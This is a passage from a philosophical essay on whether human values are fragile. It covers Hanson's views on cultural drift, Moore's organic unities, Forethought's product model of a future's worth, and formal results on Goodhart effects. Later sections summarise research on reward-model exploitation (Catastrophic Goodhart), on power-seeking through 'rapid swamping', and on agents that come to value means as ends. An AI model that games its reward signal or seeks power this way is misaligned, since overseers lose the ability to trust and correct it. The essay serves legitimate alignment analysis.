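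Hanson's third doubt is about the assumption that all influence comes early and then disappears. He says people might instead react to varied behaviour over a long period and reward some of it. This resembles Grace's point about correction, and it is a serious possibility for AI systems. In a long line of descendants, though, the values of the people doing the rewarding also drift, because each generation answers to the one before it rather than to the first.

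Aaronson said that people would accept a change of 1% per generation even if it eventually led to a very different future. If each generation keeps 99% of what remains of the first generation's values, about 37% is left after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500. If values instead move by the same amount in a random direction each generation, 100 steps typically carry them only about as far as ten steps in a straight line. Influence between neighbouring generations can keep each step small, but to limit the total distance, something has to pull values back towards where they started, such as a shared brain, old books that people still read or an environment that keeps rewarding the same things.

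### From one song to anything like music

Whether drift counts as a loss also depends on how generally we describe what we want to keep. Hanson illustrated this for Grace with what Lantz's account calls a hierarchy of abstraction. Someone might like a particular song but be content for it to disappear as long as people still liked hip hop, and content for hip hop to disappear as long as people still liked music. Perhaps even music could go, if people still enjoyed something complex, difficult and impressive that gave them room for skill and expression. Hanson asked where in this hierarchy one should stop, and said it bothered him that there was no principle for choosing.

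Grace answered that people have a reason to preserve whatever they do value. She likes broccoli, and she also likes eating foods she enjoys. She wouldn't mind enjoying different foods, but she would mind no longer caring whether she enjoyed her food. That puts her at least one rung up the ladder for food, but it doesn't determine which rung anyone else should be on, and she might be on a different one for friendship.

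Hanson doubts that most people know which of their values they want their descendants to keep. We can infer what people value from their choices, but the inference is precise only for options close to the ones they faced. A shopper's receipts show how she trades apples against pears, but little about whether she would want her descendants to eat at all if they could live without food. Hanson said that he has no strong feelings about choices that remote, and that people often can't tell which of their goals are fundamental. They may not know, for example, whether they want profits so that others will like them or want to be liked so that they can make profits.

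A person can value something at several levels of generality at once. Suppose a listener places 60% of the worth of her musical life on music in general, 30% on hip hop and 10% on her favourite hip hop songs, and that these amounts add up. If her descendants have never heard of hip hop but love some other music, they keep 60% of what she cared about. The same descendants, with the same music, would keep all of it if she had cared only about music in general, and none of it if she had cared only about the songs.

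This eases the tension in Hanson's argument. A Greek who cared about beautiful temples to Apollo could see a great loss in the modern world, while one who cared about beautiful buildings could see a great gain. Most of what mattered can survive huge changes in custom, provided that enough of it was general rather than tied to particular customs.

However, the ladder doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who is already quite high up it because he would welcome a strange galactic civilisation. Some of its rungs are also too broad for almost anyone to accept. "Wanting to make more of something", for example, covers paperclips as well as music. Grace imagined a world in which all that happens is that a number in a ledger gets bigger, and she was fairly sure that it would lack whatever she cares about, even though she couldn't say exactly what that was. So someone can be unsure where to stop on the ladder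 and still be confident that some descriptions go too far. Hanson himself told Mowshowitz that vast uniformity would be disappointing, because he hopes for complexity and interacting parts.

### Successors who inherited nothing

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a different argument for guarded optimism. He asked when an unaligned AI, meaning one that isn't trying to do what people want, would still be a good successor to humanity. He would count it as one if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of human extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth zero and the aligned future is worth 100, a good successor's future must be worth at least 90.

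Christiano warns against confusing whether an AI can be harmed or deserves sympathy with whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. The long-run future depends mostly on the second question. He thinks people become optimistic too easily by comparing AI systems to children, when they could just as well compare them to corporations and imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit.

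Even so, he thinks that some unaligned successors would pass. His main example is a civilisation that evolves inside a computer simulation of Earth. He would find it particularly likely to be a good successor if it came from the same range of possible civilisations as ours. He has a weak intuition that it would make no big moral difference if the simulated planets were 10% smaller on average, or if the population were smaller and evolved for more generations. Part of his case rests on fairness between civilisations, which is a reason to share control but doesn't show that the other civilisation's world would be good. His intuition about these changes, however, bears directly on fragility, because Christiano's simulated people inherit no values from us, let alone in the detail that Yudkowsky requires. They may resemble us because a similar process made them.

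A commenter objected that Christiano would welcome these people only because he expects them to share human values at some level. That seems right, so the example suggests only that worth can arise again without inheritance when the conditions are similar. It gives little reason for optimism about minds that arise in very different conditions. Another comment gives a reason not to rely on value arising by accident. If an AI wants to make some object for its own reasons, and the object turns out to have valuable experiences, the amount of value will probably still be small because nobody is trying to produce it.

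Christiano guessed that the moral value of unaligned AI would recover about 25% of the expected value that people lose by building it, though he said that more thought could move the figure to zero or to more than 90%. The 25% is an average, so it doesn't mean that a typical AI future is a quarter as good. A one-in-four chance of all the value would give the same figure. The average is also far below his own threshold of 90%, which is why it matters *which* unaligned AI people build. A later post, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, suggests that pessimism about such futures often comes from a stereotype that AI will have alien or random preferences unless people make extraordinary efforts to align it.

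### Why Hanson fears cultural drift

Hanson nonetheless fears cultural drift. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises his 2024 talk at the Manifest conference, where he said there would be "hell to pay". Cultures used to compete, and those whose customs worked badly shrank or disappeared. In the last few centuries, many cultures have merged into a few, and famine and war have killed fewer people. Customs still change, but selection against harmful changes is now much weaker. Hanson sees falling fertility as one result. He expects several centuries of shrinking population and very little innovation, after which groups such as the Amish could dominate. He says the Amish double every twenty years, which would multiply their numbers about a thousandfold in two centuries.

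His complaint here is about *maladaptive* drift, meaning change that makes a culture worse at sustaining itself. A culture could keep all of its values and still suffer from it. Suppose the engineer's copies care about novelty as much as she did but adopt a custom of never training replacements. They would build fewer new bridges because they had lost the means, even though they still wanted to build them. Descendants with strange values, meanwhile, could run a thriving civilisation. Hanson can therefore fear maladaptive drift and tolerate strange values without contradiction. Both views appear on a page for Info-Tech's *Our Guest Robin Hanson Discusses*, which says that people should think of AI as their descendants and that the greatest risk is that humanity loses its ability to evolve culturally. The podcast The Trajectory similarly describes his warning that the present world order will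 probably collapse and give way to a more adaptive successor.

Hanson does think that a change of values can be a loss by the standards of the people who came before. The writer of the summary asks why it would be bad for a more adaptive culture to replace ours, since that is how selection is supposed to work. The reply, evidently Hanson's own, is that we value things about our culture that would be lost if very different cultures replaced it, and that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to prevent its fall. In the talk, he described several centuries of decline as pretty bad but not existential, which implies a loss well short of total.

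## How the worth of a future depends on its components

Hanson expects drift to destroy a good deal of the future's value but not nearly all of it, while Yudkowsky thinks the loss of one component could destroy nearly all of it. They could disagree in this way even if they agreed about exactly what a future contained, because its worth also depends on how the components combine.

Suppose there are ten components of value, and give each a score from 0 to 1 for how fully a future realises it. Three simple rules turn the ten scores into a single number:

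weighted sum = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

product = x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀

minimum = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, x₁₀

Here x₁ is one component's score, w₁ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. If all ten components matter equally, each weight is 0.1 and the sum is the average score.

| What happens to the scores | Equally weighted sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One falls to 0, the rest stay at 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
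| All ten fall to 0.9 | 0.9 | about 0.35 | 0.9 |
| One falls to 0.9, the rest stay at 1 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Losing one component entirely reduces a future's worth by a tenth under the sum, and to zero under the product and the minimum. Small losses in every component are serious only under the product, where each one removes a tenth of the remaining worth.

Suppose the engineer's copies, with their slightly weaker taste for variety, build a world that scores 0.9 for novelty and 1 for everything else. None of the three rules makes that ruinous. Defending claim (c), that almost any small change in values would be ruinous, requires showing either that many small losses would occur together or that a small change in what agents want can greatly reduce the value of the world they build.

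The product also depends, awkwardly, on how finely we divide the components. If contact with reality counts as one component and scores 0.9, it multiplies the total by 0.9. If we divide it into true beliefs, real friendships and real achievements, each scoring 0.9, together they multiply the total by about 0.73, although the future is the same. With a hundred components at 0.9, the product is about 0.00003, so anyone could make value look fragile by listing more components.

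One fix is to raise each score to the power of its weight before multiplying. For ten equal components, that means taking the tenth root of the product. Ten scores of 0.9 give 0.9, and a single 0 gives 0, but a single score of 0.01 gives 0.63 if the other nine are 1. Multiplying the components can therefore make the deletion of one ruinous without making small losses ruinous too.

Yudkowsky's own position needs a mixed rule, because he says that some single losses would empty the future and others wouldn't. Under the product and the minimum, even the loss of humour would empty it. A simple rule that fits what he says makes a couple of components, perhaps consciousness and variety, multiply the average of the other eight:

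worth = consciousness × variety × (average of the other eight)

A future without consciousness is then worth 0, and one without humour is worth 0.875.

### Goods that need each other

The classic case against simply adding up the values of the components comes from G. E. Moore. *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of his 1903 book *Principia Ethica*, describes wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. Moore called these wholes organic unities. His example is the awareness of a beautiful object. The object is worth little if nobody is aware of it, and awareness alone is worth little too, but awareness of the object is worth a great deal.

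Moore distinguished a part of a good thing from a means to it. Both may be necessary for the good thing to exist, but only the part belongs to it. For example, a concert hall is a means to hearing a symphony and might be replaced by headphones, but hearing is part of what is good about listening to a symphony and can't be replaced by anything else.

*The Significance of Value Additivity* mentions several everyday examples of non-additive value, including a team of mediocre footballers who coordinate well and beat a team of brilliant loners, tasty ingredients that make a disgusting dish, and a knife and fork that are much more useful together than apart. The cutlery example fits the minimum rule, since twenty knives and one fork make only one place setting. The disgusting dish fits none of the three rules, because each of them implies that more of a good ingredient never makes the whole worse.

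Organic unities therefore show that a future's worth isn't always the sum of its components' values, but they don't show that it is the product. Losing a component also affects only the wholes it belongs to. If nobody hears a concert, the concert loses its worth, but the dinner party next door is as good as before. On Moore's account, losing one component would make the whole future worthless only if that component were part of nearly everything else of value. Consciousness may well be such a component, but humour surely isn't, which gives Yudkowsky a principled reason for treating the two losses differently.

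Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, applied a similar idea to a single life. He distinguished three kinds of theory about what is best for someone. Under hedonistic theories, it is whatever makes the person's life happiest. Under desire-fulfilment theories, it is whatever best fulfils their desires throughout life. Under objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

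Parfit suggests that hedonists and defenders of objective lists may each have half the truth, and that what is good for someone is a composite. Knowledge, love and rational activity might be worth nothing to a person who takes no pleasure in them, and pleasure might be worth nothing if it comes from the wrong things. This would explain why Yudkowsky's deceived mind, which has all the feelings of discovery and friendship without the reality, seems to have so little of value. However, Parfit's suggestion is about what makes an individual life good, and a future contains many lives.

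Suppose half the people in a future have full pleasure and no worthwhile activity, and the other half have full activity and no pleasure. Multiplying the population averages gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Multiplying within each life and then averaging gives 0, because every life lacks something essential. Now suppose one person in ten has full activity but no pleasure, and everyone else has both in full. Both methods give 0.9. So a component can disappear from many lives without ruining the future, provided it survives in the rest.

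*The additive fallacy* (Kagan 1988) criticizes the assumption of additivity in arguments about right and wrong action. What Shelly Kagan calls a contrast argument compares two cases that differ in only one respect and infers how much that respect matters in general. In a pair of cases from James Rachels, one man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance and another watches his cousin drown for the same reason. They seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. This follows only if a factor contributes the same amount in every case. If factors interact, whether someone kills or lets die could make no moral difference in Rachels's cases but be important in others.

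Yudkowsky's imaginary minds also work as contrast arguments, since each is a nearly human mind with one thing removed. If the intuitions are right, they show how much value is lost when only that thing is missing, but not how much boredom would matter in very different minds. The same caution applies to a critic who concludes that novelty matters little because a man can eat the same lunch and walk the same route for forty years and be content. His friends, his books and the weather may supply variety that a universe of identical moments would lack.

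The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends the additive view in *Is value additive?*. He argues that we can always work out how good something is by adding up the value of each of its features, though he acknowledges that this view seems unpopular in both ethics and economics. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on Moore's principle, partly by discussing Schadenfreude, or pleasure at another person's misfortune. Schadenfreude looks like an organic unity because the pleasure seems to make the situation worse, even though pleasure is normally good. A defender of the additive view can reply that this kind of pleasure was never good.

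Instead of listing enjoyment and discovery as separate goods that interact, we can list *enjoyed discovery* as one good and add it to enjoyed friendship, enjoyed music and so on. The total is now a sum, but losing enjoyment would still remove every item. So adding goods together limits the damage from losing one component only if the items really are separate. Someone who claims that values simply add still has to say what the items are.

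### Forethought's product model

Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill apply the product to entire futures in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the long-run future might go well. They ask how likely a really good future is if nobody tries especially hard to bring it about.

Their scale puts extinction at 0 and a "best feasible" future, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, at 1. They call a future mostly great if it scores above 0.5 and a eutopia if it scores above 0.9. Scores are defined by gambles, so a future is worth 0.5 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and near-term extinction. A score of 0.97 for the copies' world would mean that the engineer, on reflection, would consider it as good as a 97% chance of the best reachable world and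 a 3% chance of extinction.

Under this definition, good scores aren't obviously hard to get. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, who are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They have replaced war with bargaining and restored the natural world, and there is very little animal suffering. Most people would surely prefer a guarantee of this future to a coin toss with extinction on one side. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill and finm (2025; "finm" is Moorhouse's username) admit that intuition strongly favours this future over a 10% chance of the best case, but they think the intuition is mistaken.

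One reason is that the inhabitants could be making a terrible mistake without noticing. They might own digital minds and treat them as ordinary software. They might instead give those minds full voting rights and soon become a small minority, which would be a disaster if human values are distinctively important. They might also fill their world with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no autonomy or growth. If hedonism is true, those machines could be the best possible use of resources, but on an objective list theory they might be nearly worthless. The theories of wellbeing that Parfit distinguished give similar advice today, because money, health and education help people on all of them, but a civilisation that could design new minds would have to choose between them.

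These examples don't all count against the future by the same standard. Moorhouse and MacAskill claim only that there is often no safe option acceptable on every reasonable view, and they stress that they aren't saying which answers are right. If we judge a future by the values present people would hold on reflection, a flaw on Moorhouse and MacAskill's list lowers the score only if those people would then care about it.

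To show how one flaw can outweigh many successes, Forethought gives six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021. Forethought then considers a future whose worth is the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The expected average of the factors is 0.5 for any N, but their expected product is 2⁻ᴺ, which halves with each added factor. With five factors, the expected worth is about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. By the same arithmetic, only about 1.5% of futures score at least 0.24, half of the 99.9th-percentile score.

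Much of this pessimism comes from assuming that the scores are uniformly distributed. That assumption may fairly represent ignorance about the entire future, but the scores of descendants who start with human values and drift a little are not random draws. If each of the five factors were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.9 and 1, the expected product would be about 0.77.

In the discussion of the summary, Moorhouse points out that making the factors more correlated can greatly improve the expected value of the future without improving the expected value of any one factor. If all five factors always took the same value instead of varying independently, the expected product would rise from 1/32 to 1/6, because high scores would coincide. A society that is good at spotting one kind of mistake may well be good at spotting others, so the factors may be correlated.

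The essay's most familiar illustration also suggests that a flaw does less damage than it would if the components of value were multiplied together. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a person for whom everything is going well except for chronic pain or severe depression, and say that this person's wellbeing might be much closer to that of a median life than to that of the best lives. That is plausible, but a median life is still worth a great deal. The illustration shows that one flaw can remove much of the difference between an ordinary life and an excellent one, which is far less than nearly all of a life's value.

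Finally, the model can't represent futures that are worse than extinction. If scores could be negative, multiplying two negative scores would give a positive result, so suffering has to be treated differently from missing goods.

### Whether worth grows with resources

Moorhouse and MacAskill also give an argument that doesn't depend on the product. They call a moral view "fussy" if very few futures (under 1%, say) would be mostly great by its standard when people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. They call it "easygoing" if many futures would be.

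On a linear view, twice the resources, used equally well, can produce twice the worth. This view is very fussy. Our descendants could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. The descendants would also have to use the galaxies in nearly the best way. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the best uses of matter and energy are far better than almost all the others, as the most intense experiences seem far better than ordinary good ones. They quote Dostoevsky's claim that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt during his epilepsy, though they suspect he was exaggerating. If a typical happy life produced 1% as much worth per unit of resources as the best kind, a universe full of typical happy lives would score only 0.01.

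Someone who finds this absurd might say that worth levels off, so that a few excellent galaxies are almost as good as billions. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most views of this kind are fussy too. If the worth of the *whole universe* levels off, there are probably so many alien civilisations that ours makes only a tiny difference to the total, and worth would be very nearly linear over the small range that humanity can affect. Similarly, a billionaire's second extra thousand pounds is worth practically as much to her as the first, even though the benefit of money levels off over a larger range.

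To avoid this, the levelling off has to apply to the difference humanity makes, and the limit has to be low enough for our descendants to get near it. Then it matters how goods and bads combine. Forethought gives two formulas, where g is the quantity of goods and b the quantity of bads:

separate: worth = f(g) + h(b)

joint: worth = f(g − b)

In both cases, f levels off as its input grows. For example, f(x) = x/(1 + x) approaches 1. With this function, a future with ten units of good and one of bad is worth f(10) − f(1) = 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41, if we count goods and bads separately, and f(10 − 1) = 9/10 if we count them jointly. A smaller future with five units of good and no bad is worth about 0.83 either way. We should therefore prefer the smaller future if we count separately and the larger one if we count jointly.

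Counting goods and bads separately makes a view fussy about suffering. Suppose a good society around one star gets halfway to the upper limit. If goods and bads count symmetrically, one star system's worth of bads gets halfway to the lower limit. A civilisation spread over the reachable universe would produce that many bads by misusing one part in 10²² of its resources, and would then fail to be mostly great however well it used the rest.

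Joint counting gives an easygoing view, but it also has strange results. If a million galaxies of goods and a million galaxies of bads cancelled out, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. Moorhouse and MacAskill also object that if the worst futures are much worse than the best ones are good, such a view can favour extinction to avoid the risk of a very bad future.

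A forum commenter, OscarD, proposed a view that avoids the tipping problem. It multiplies the average welfare of individuals by a function of their number that levels off, so adding one more happy star system hardly changes the total value. MacAskill agreed that it avoids the problem, and said that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed the simplest version. He objected that it would still have to apply only to the difference humanity makes, and would probably also favour near-term extinction. OscarD accepted that these were important weaknesses.

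The essay concludes that easygoing views are unlikely to be right by eliminating the alternatives, so its conclusion is only as strong as the objections to each. Someone who is very confident that common-sense utopia deserves more than 0.5 can reasonably treat that confidence as evidence against one of the steps. The essay also gives an example for people who are unsure which view is right, in which an unbounded view values common-sense utopia at 0.0001 and two bounded views each value it at 0.8. With a third of one's confidence in each view, the average is about 0.53, which counts as mostly great.

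However, this average assumes that all three views put the same distance between extinction and the best feasible future. In the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under this average, the discovery would have cut the practical weight of the unbounded view to less than a billionth of what it had been, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call absurd. The methods they find more plausible give the unbounded view more influence, though they don't want to draw strong conclusions about such comparisons.

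### Shulman's criticism

In reply to the summary, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that extreme fragility undermines one of the reasons for caring about fragility. If worth is the product of a great many factors, there is so much room for improvement that making the future ten times better looks easy. But that might only raise it from a ten-billionth of the best to a billionth, because people would still get many of the factors wrong. Shulman thought more was at stake in worlds where knowledge, wealth and bargaining lead people to get things right systematically, and where the main danger is something that disrupts this, such as a whimsical permanent dictatorship.

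MacAskill answered that Shulman is right if there are a hundred factors, but may not be if there are five. If a society scores 1 on four of five factors and 0.1 on the last, fixing that one raises the product from 0.1 to 1. People might also be able to improve all the factors together. MacAskill agreed that more is at stake if future people would come to hold the best views and act on them, but not if the target is easy to hit only because worth levels off early, since the size of the stakes then depends on how one compares moral views.

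This exchange is about where effort does the most good. Shulman grants for the sake of argument that goods multiply, so his criticism shows that the number of factors is important, not that goods combine in some other way. The essay's list of possible mistakes doesn't settle that number, because its authors expect the list to be very far from complete.

### Compared with today, or with the best possible

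Suppose our descendants' values drift, and they fill the Milky Way with the equivalent of a hundred billion Earths, each as good as ours is now, but never settle beyond it. Their future would contain a hundred billion times as much good as today's world but, on a linear view, at most one 20-billionth as much as the best reachable future.

Some of the disagreement about drift disappears once people specify their baseline. Nesov objected that a future shaped by other values won't be anywhere near as good as it could have been. Hanson found such a future acceptable, if not ideal, and Grace thought that slightly wrong values might still produce a wondrous utopia. All three could be describing the same future. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow for this, saying that many futures far below their threshold would be truly wonderful in absolute terms.

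Yudkowsky is harder to reconcile with the optimists because his claim is absolute. *Value is Fragile* warns that without human values the universe will end up "seriously valueless", but a galaxy of a hundred billion flourishing Earths is far from valueless. His claim requires a score of zero or extremely close to it, because a large enough universe makes up for almost any other loss. Even his mind without boredom, which repeats one of the best experiences a trillion times, does as well as about ten billion different ones if each repeat is worth 1% of the original. This is a terrible waste of a universe, but it could easily be worth more than everything that has happened on Earth so far. If repeats are worth nothing, a larger universe can't make up for the loss.

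Once both sides use today's world as the baseline, they still disagree about whether drift would remove some component completely, or move its target so far that nothing of the original is left, and whether the rest is worth anything without it. Hanson's guess that joy is common among minds is directly relevant to this dispute, but the copies' nine hours instead of ten are not, since no rule considered here turns a slightly lower score into a zero.

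If both sides use the best reachable future as the baseline, they can still disagree about whether worth keeps growing with resources and how much better the best uses are than the good ones. To blame drift for a low score, one also has to show that descendants who kept our values would have done much better. On a fussy view, even descendants with exactly our values might reach only 0.030, because they never settled other galaxies or got some question about digital minds wrong. If drifted descendants reached 0.027, drift would have reduced that worth by a tenth, but 97% of the attainable worth would have been lost even without drift.

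## How a difference in values becomes a difference in outcomes

A future's worth depends on what it contains, which depends on what the minds in charge of it choose. The size of a change in their values doesn't determine how much the outcome changes. Copies of the engineer who care a tenth less about novelty might build a world with a tenth less novelty, one she could hardly tell from her own favourite, or one with no novelty at all.

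Alex Turner, an AI researcher, thought the argument over Grace's post had gone wrong on this point. In his view, fragility is how much the worth of the outcome changes when the starting values change, given some process that turns values into outcomes. A claim of fragility is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the change and the process. Even if two people agree about how the machines' values would differ from ours, the one who pictures a single immensely powerful machine maximising a fixed standard will probably call value fragile, while the one who pictures many half-reliable systems that people keep repairing will probably call it sturdy.

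John Wentworth, who also works on AI alignment, asked what it means for two sets of values to be close. Two descriptions that seem nearly identical to people may be far apart in a neural network's representation of the world. He prefers to ask which measures of distance make value fragile, and then which measure suits a given scenario. In an economy of AI-run companies, for example, two outcomes might count as close if they were about equally profitable, however different they were to live in. For descendants, the natural measure is how far a value tends to shift in one copying or one upbringing.

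Carlsmith defines fragility more carefully. Given two agents whose values on reflection differ slightly, value is fragile if we should expect a future optimised very intensely for one agent's values to be quite low in value by the other's. He separates this from the claim that people with slightly different psychologies would still hold different values after careful thought. Either claim can be true without the other, and an ordinary difference in temperament is ruinous only if both are true. If the engineer and her copy would reason their way to the same values, the fragility of value wouldn't matter to them. If they would end up with slightly different values but value isn't fragile, each could be content with a future optimised for the other's values.

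### Changing the weights

Suppose that reflection has done its work and the copies' values still differ. To keep the arithmetic short, let the engineer judge a world only by its pleasure and novelty, and let her need both:

worth = √(pleasure × novelty)

There is one unit of resources to divide between them. She would spend half on each. A successor who gives pleasure a weight of w maximises pleasureʷ × novelty¹⁻ʷ instead, and does so by spending w on pleasure and the rest on novelty. By the engineer's standard, the successor's world then achieves this share of attainable worth:

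share = 2√(w(1 − w))

| Successor's weight on pleasure | Share of attainable worth |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 98% |
| 0.9 | 60% |
| 0.99 | about 20% |
| 1 | 0 |

Small errors cause very little loss here because the engineer's favourite split is like the top of a smooth hill, where a step to either side loses hardly any height. Halving a small error cuts the loss to about a quarter.

We can apply this to her copies by assuming that their weight on novelty starts at 0.5 and falls in proportion to the hours of leisure they would give up for it. After 5,000 copyings, when they would give up nine hours instead of ten, the share is 99.5%. After 50,000 it is about 76%, and after 500,000 it is below 1%, so reweighting eventually amounts to deletion, but most of the loss comes late.

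The loss can also differ depending on whose values are used to measure it. A successor who cares only about pleasure would create a world worth nothing by the engineer's standards, but her half-and-half world would be worth half of the attainable maximum by the successor's. More power doesn't increase the share of value lost in this example. With a galaxy's resources instead of one unit, a successor with a weight of 0.6 still achieves 98% of what the engineer would consider attainable.

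However, the formula assumes that the successor also needs both components. Suppose it adds them instead, as 0.51 × pleasure + 0.49 × novelty. Each unit of resources then adds slightly more value when spent on pleasure, so the successor spends nothing on novelty and the engineer's share is zero. Both have almost equal weights, but only the successor treats the two goods as interchangeable. If the engineer also added them, with the weights reversed, the all-pleasure world would score 0.49 out of a possible 0.51, or 96%. Drift in how people combine their values could therefore do more damage than drift in the weights, and a questionnaire about how much they care for each thing might not detect it.

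### Moving the target

A changed target behaves differently, because the successor may pursue its version of novelty or happiness as devotedly as the engineer pursued hers. Let d be the distance between the two targets, and let worth by her standard fall with distance as

worth = exp(−d²/2s²)

where s measures how forgiving her standard is. A shift of half of s leaves 88% of the worth, a shift of s leaves 61%, a shift of 2s leaves 14%, and a shift of 3s leaves about 1%.

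The curve is an assumption, but it separates how far the target has moved from how far it can move before she minds, which people often confuse. The value of s is tiny for MIRI's telephone numbers and large for street addresses. Her tolerance can also vary with direction. For example, she might not mind at all if her descendants' music uses scales she has never heard, but mind very much if no one is listening to it.

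A target with many details is more vulnerable to drift. If one detail moves by 0.3s, she keeps about 96% of the value. Independent shifts combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so if a hundred details each move by 0.3s, the whole target moves 3s and she keeps about 1%. This may be the best argument for Yudkowsky's worry about the hidden details in short English words. It requires that nearly all the details shift and that an error in one reduces the worth of everything else.

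A target that moves 0.01s per generation in a constant direction is 3s away after 300 generations. Random steps of the same size would typically take about 90,000 generations to move it that far.

### Staying close everywhere

Suppose the engineer's score and the successor's score never differ by more than e for *any* possible future. Then, by the engineer's scoring, the successor's favourite future is at most 2e worse than her own favourite. This bound doesn't depend on the shape of any curve.

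The proof is one line. Call her favourite future a and the successor's b. Then

u(b) ≥ v(b) − e ≥ v(a) − e ≥ u(a) − 2e

The outer steps hold because the scores differ by at most e, and the middle step holds because the successor prefers b. If her best future scores 100 and e is 1, the successor will choose a future that scores at least 98 by her standard, no matter how many futures it searches.

This bound covers many cases of mild reweighting. Suppose worth is a weighted sum of components, each scored from 0 to 1, and drift moves 0.01 of the weight from novelty to pleasure. No future's score changes by more than 0.01, so the loss is at most 0.02 and may be zero.

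A change in values that looks small can still have large effects. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the example of a system that slightly overvalues situations in which people drink green tea. The system is misaligned, but that alone is no reason to expect a catastrophe. The paper suggests that a catastrophe might require something stronger, such as "rapid swamping", where a system values some goal so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the badness of humanity losing control. Whether overvaluing tea leads to swamping depends on whether the value of tea levels off. If each cup adds a thousandth of a point without limit, the system would trade a world worth 100 points for anything over 100,000 cups.

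Valuing a means even slightly for its own sake can do similar damage. Suppose that opening a finished bridge is worth 100 points to the engineer and that she can do it once every 1,000 days, so she averages 0.1 points a day. Getting the funding approved is a necessary step but has no worth of its own to her. If her copies come to enjoy having approved funding for its own sake, at 5 points a day, they will do best by their own standard if they keep the money and never build anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a similar result for a model in which an agent must wait a long time between visits to the real goal. A slight reward for the instrumental goal then makes the agent stay there permanently. The 5 points are only a twentieth of what an opening is worth, but they are fifty times what the engineer could achieve on an average day, so the 2e bound does not usefully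 limit her loss.

This kind of drift adds a component that used to be only a means. It deserves more attention than it gets in arguments about descendants, because people do come to value means for their own sake. Savings and status are familiar examples.

### Errors that a search will find

The bound also gives no protection when two standards agree about almost every option but disagree greatly about a few. A tenant who picks the cheapest of three advertised flats will probably get a cheap flat. But if she sorts a million listings by rent, and twenty of them are missing a zero, the cheapest is almost certainly a misprint, and its rank gives no information about the flat. This problem, called extremal Goodhart, arises because she searches more listings, not because the adverts are less accurate.

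Carlsmith sketches the rest of the argument for expecting a worthless future. Once scores by the wrong standard no longer correlate with true worth, we should expect the top-scoring option to be worth about as much as one picked at random. A random flat is probably habitable, but people like Yudkowsky think a random arrangement of the matter and energy in the reachable universe would be of no interest at all.

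How badly the correlation breaks down depends partly on how common very large errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a standard way of training language models. Developers train a system to predict which answers people prefer, then train the model to score well by those predictions, usually with a penalty for straying from its original behaviour. If the errors in the predictions have a light tail, meaning that big errors become rare very quickly, as when landlords round their rents, relaxing the penalty lets real usefulness rise without limit. If the errors have a heavy tail, like those caused by lost zeros, some models can score as highly as you like while being no more useful than the original.

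Kwa and colleagues measured some existing reward systems and found errors that looked light-tailed, though they warn that heavy tails are common in the world and could appear in future systems. Their bad case is also milder than an empty universe, since the model ends up about as useful as it began. Errors scattered unpredictably over the options most resemble a changed target that is wrong in a few odd places, and the result doesn't model the deletion of a component from the target.

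Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, examine the case where the scattered errors do as much damage as possible. They imagine researchers who can guarantee that a machine's values pass some test of similarity to human values, and who then let it optimise without limit. In the paper, a machine's values are catastrophic if the outcome's value by human standards falls to the lowest possible level as the machine's power grows, whichever method of optimisation it uses.

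In the simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, and the test limits how many of them the machine may score differently from people. The example is a railway junction with two switches and two trains. People score the four settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. A machine that agrees about the first three settings but scores the crash at 1 will cause the crash. If people give no state a perfect score, a single allowed error is enough to let the machine bring about the worst one. Twenty switches have over a million settings, and the researchers would have to check them all to rule out such an error.

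There is again room for error in a machine's values if people regard many states as perfect. If 300 of 1,000 states are perfect, the machine's values would ordinarily have to be wrong about at least 301 states before they could be catastrophic in this strict sense. Easygoing moral views leave room for error for much the same reason, since a successor that misses one excellent future can still reach another.

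The result is worse for continuous worlds. Some catastrophic values will pass any test that allows disagreement in some small region, however strict the test is. We can construct them by taking human values and adding a spike at the worst possible state, so that this state gets the maximum score. If the spike is thin enough, the altered values pass the test, and a strong enough optimiser will still reach the tip. This is consistent with the 2e bound because the two sets of values disagree completely at the tip. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, Cross's informal account of the paper, accepts that closeness everywhere would rule out the worst cases, but argues that nobody could feasibly guarantee it, since a change in one tiny region can sharply increase the largest difference between the two.

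These theorems show that catastrophic values exist, but Cross and colleagues are clear that they don't show such values are likely, and call the spiked example "not particularly natural". Estimating a probability would require knowing which wrong values training tends to produce. It is reasonable to guess that they are simple, but the probability can then be almost arbitrarily large or small, depending on the formal language used to measure simplicity.

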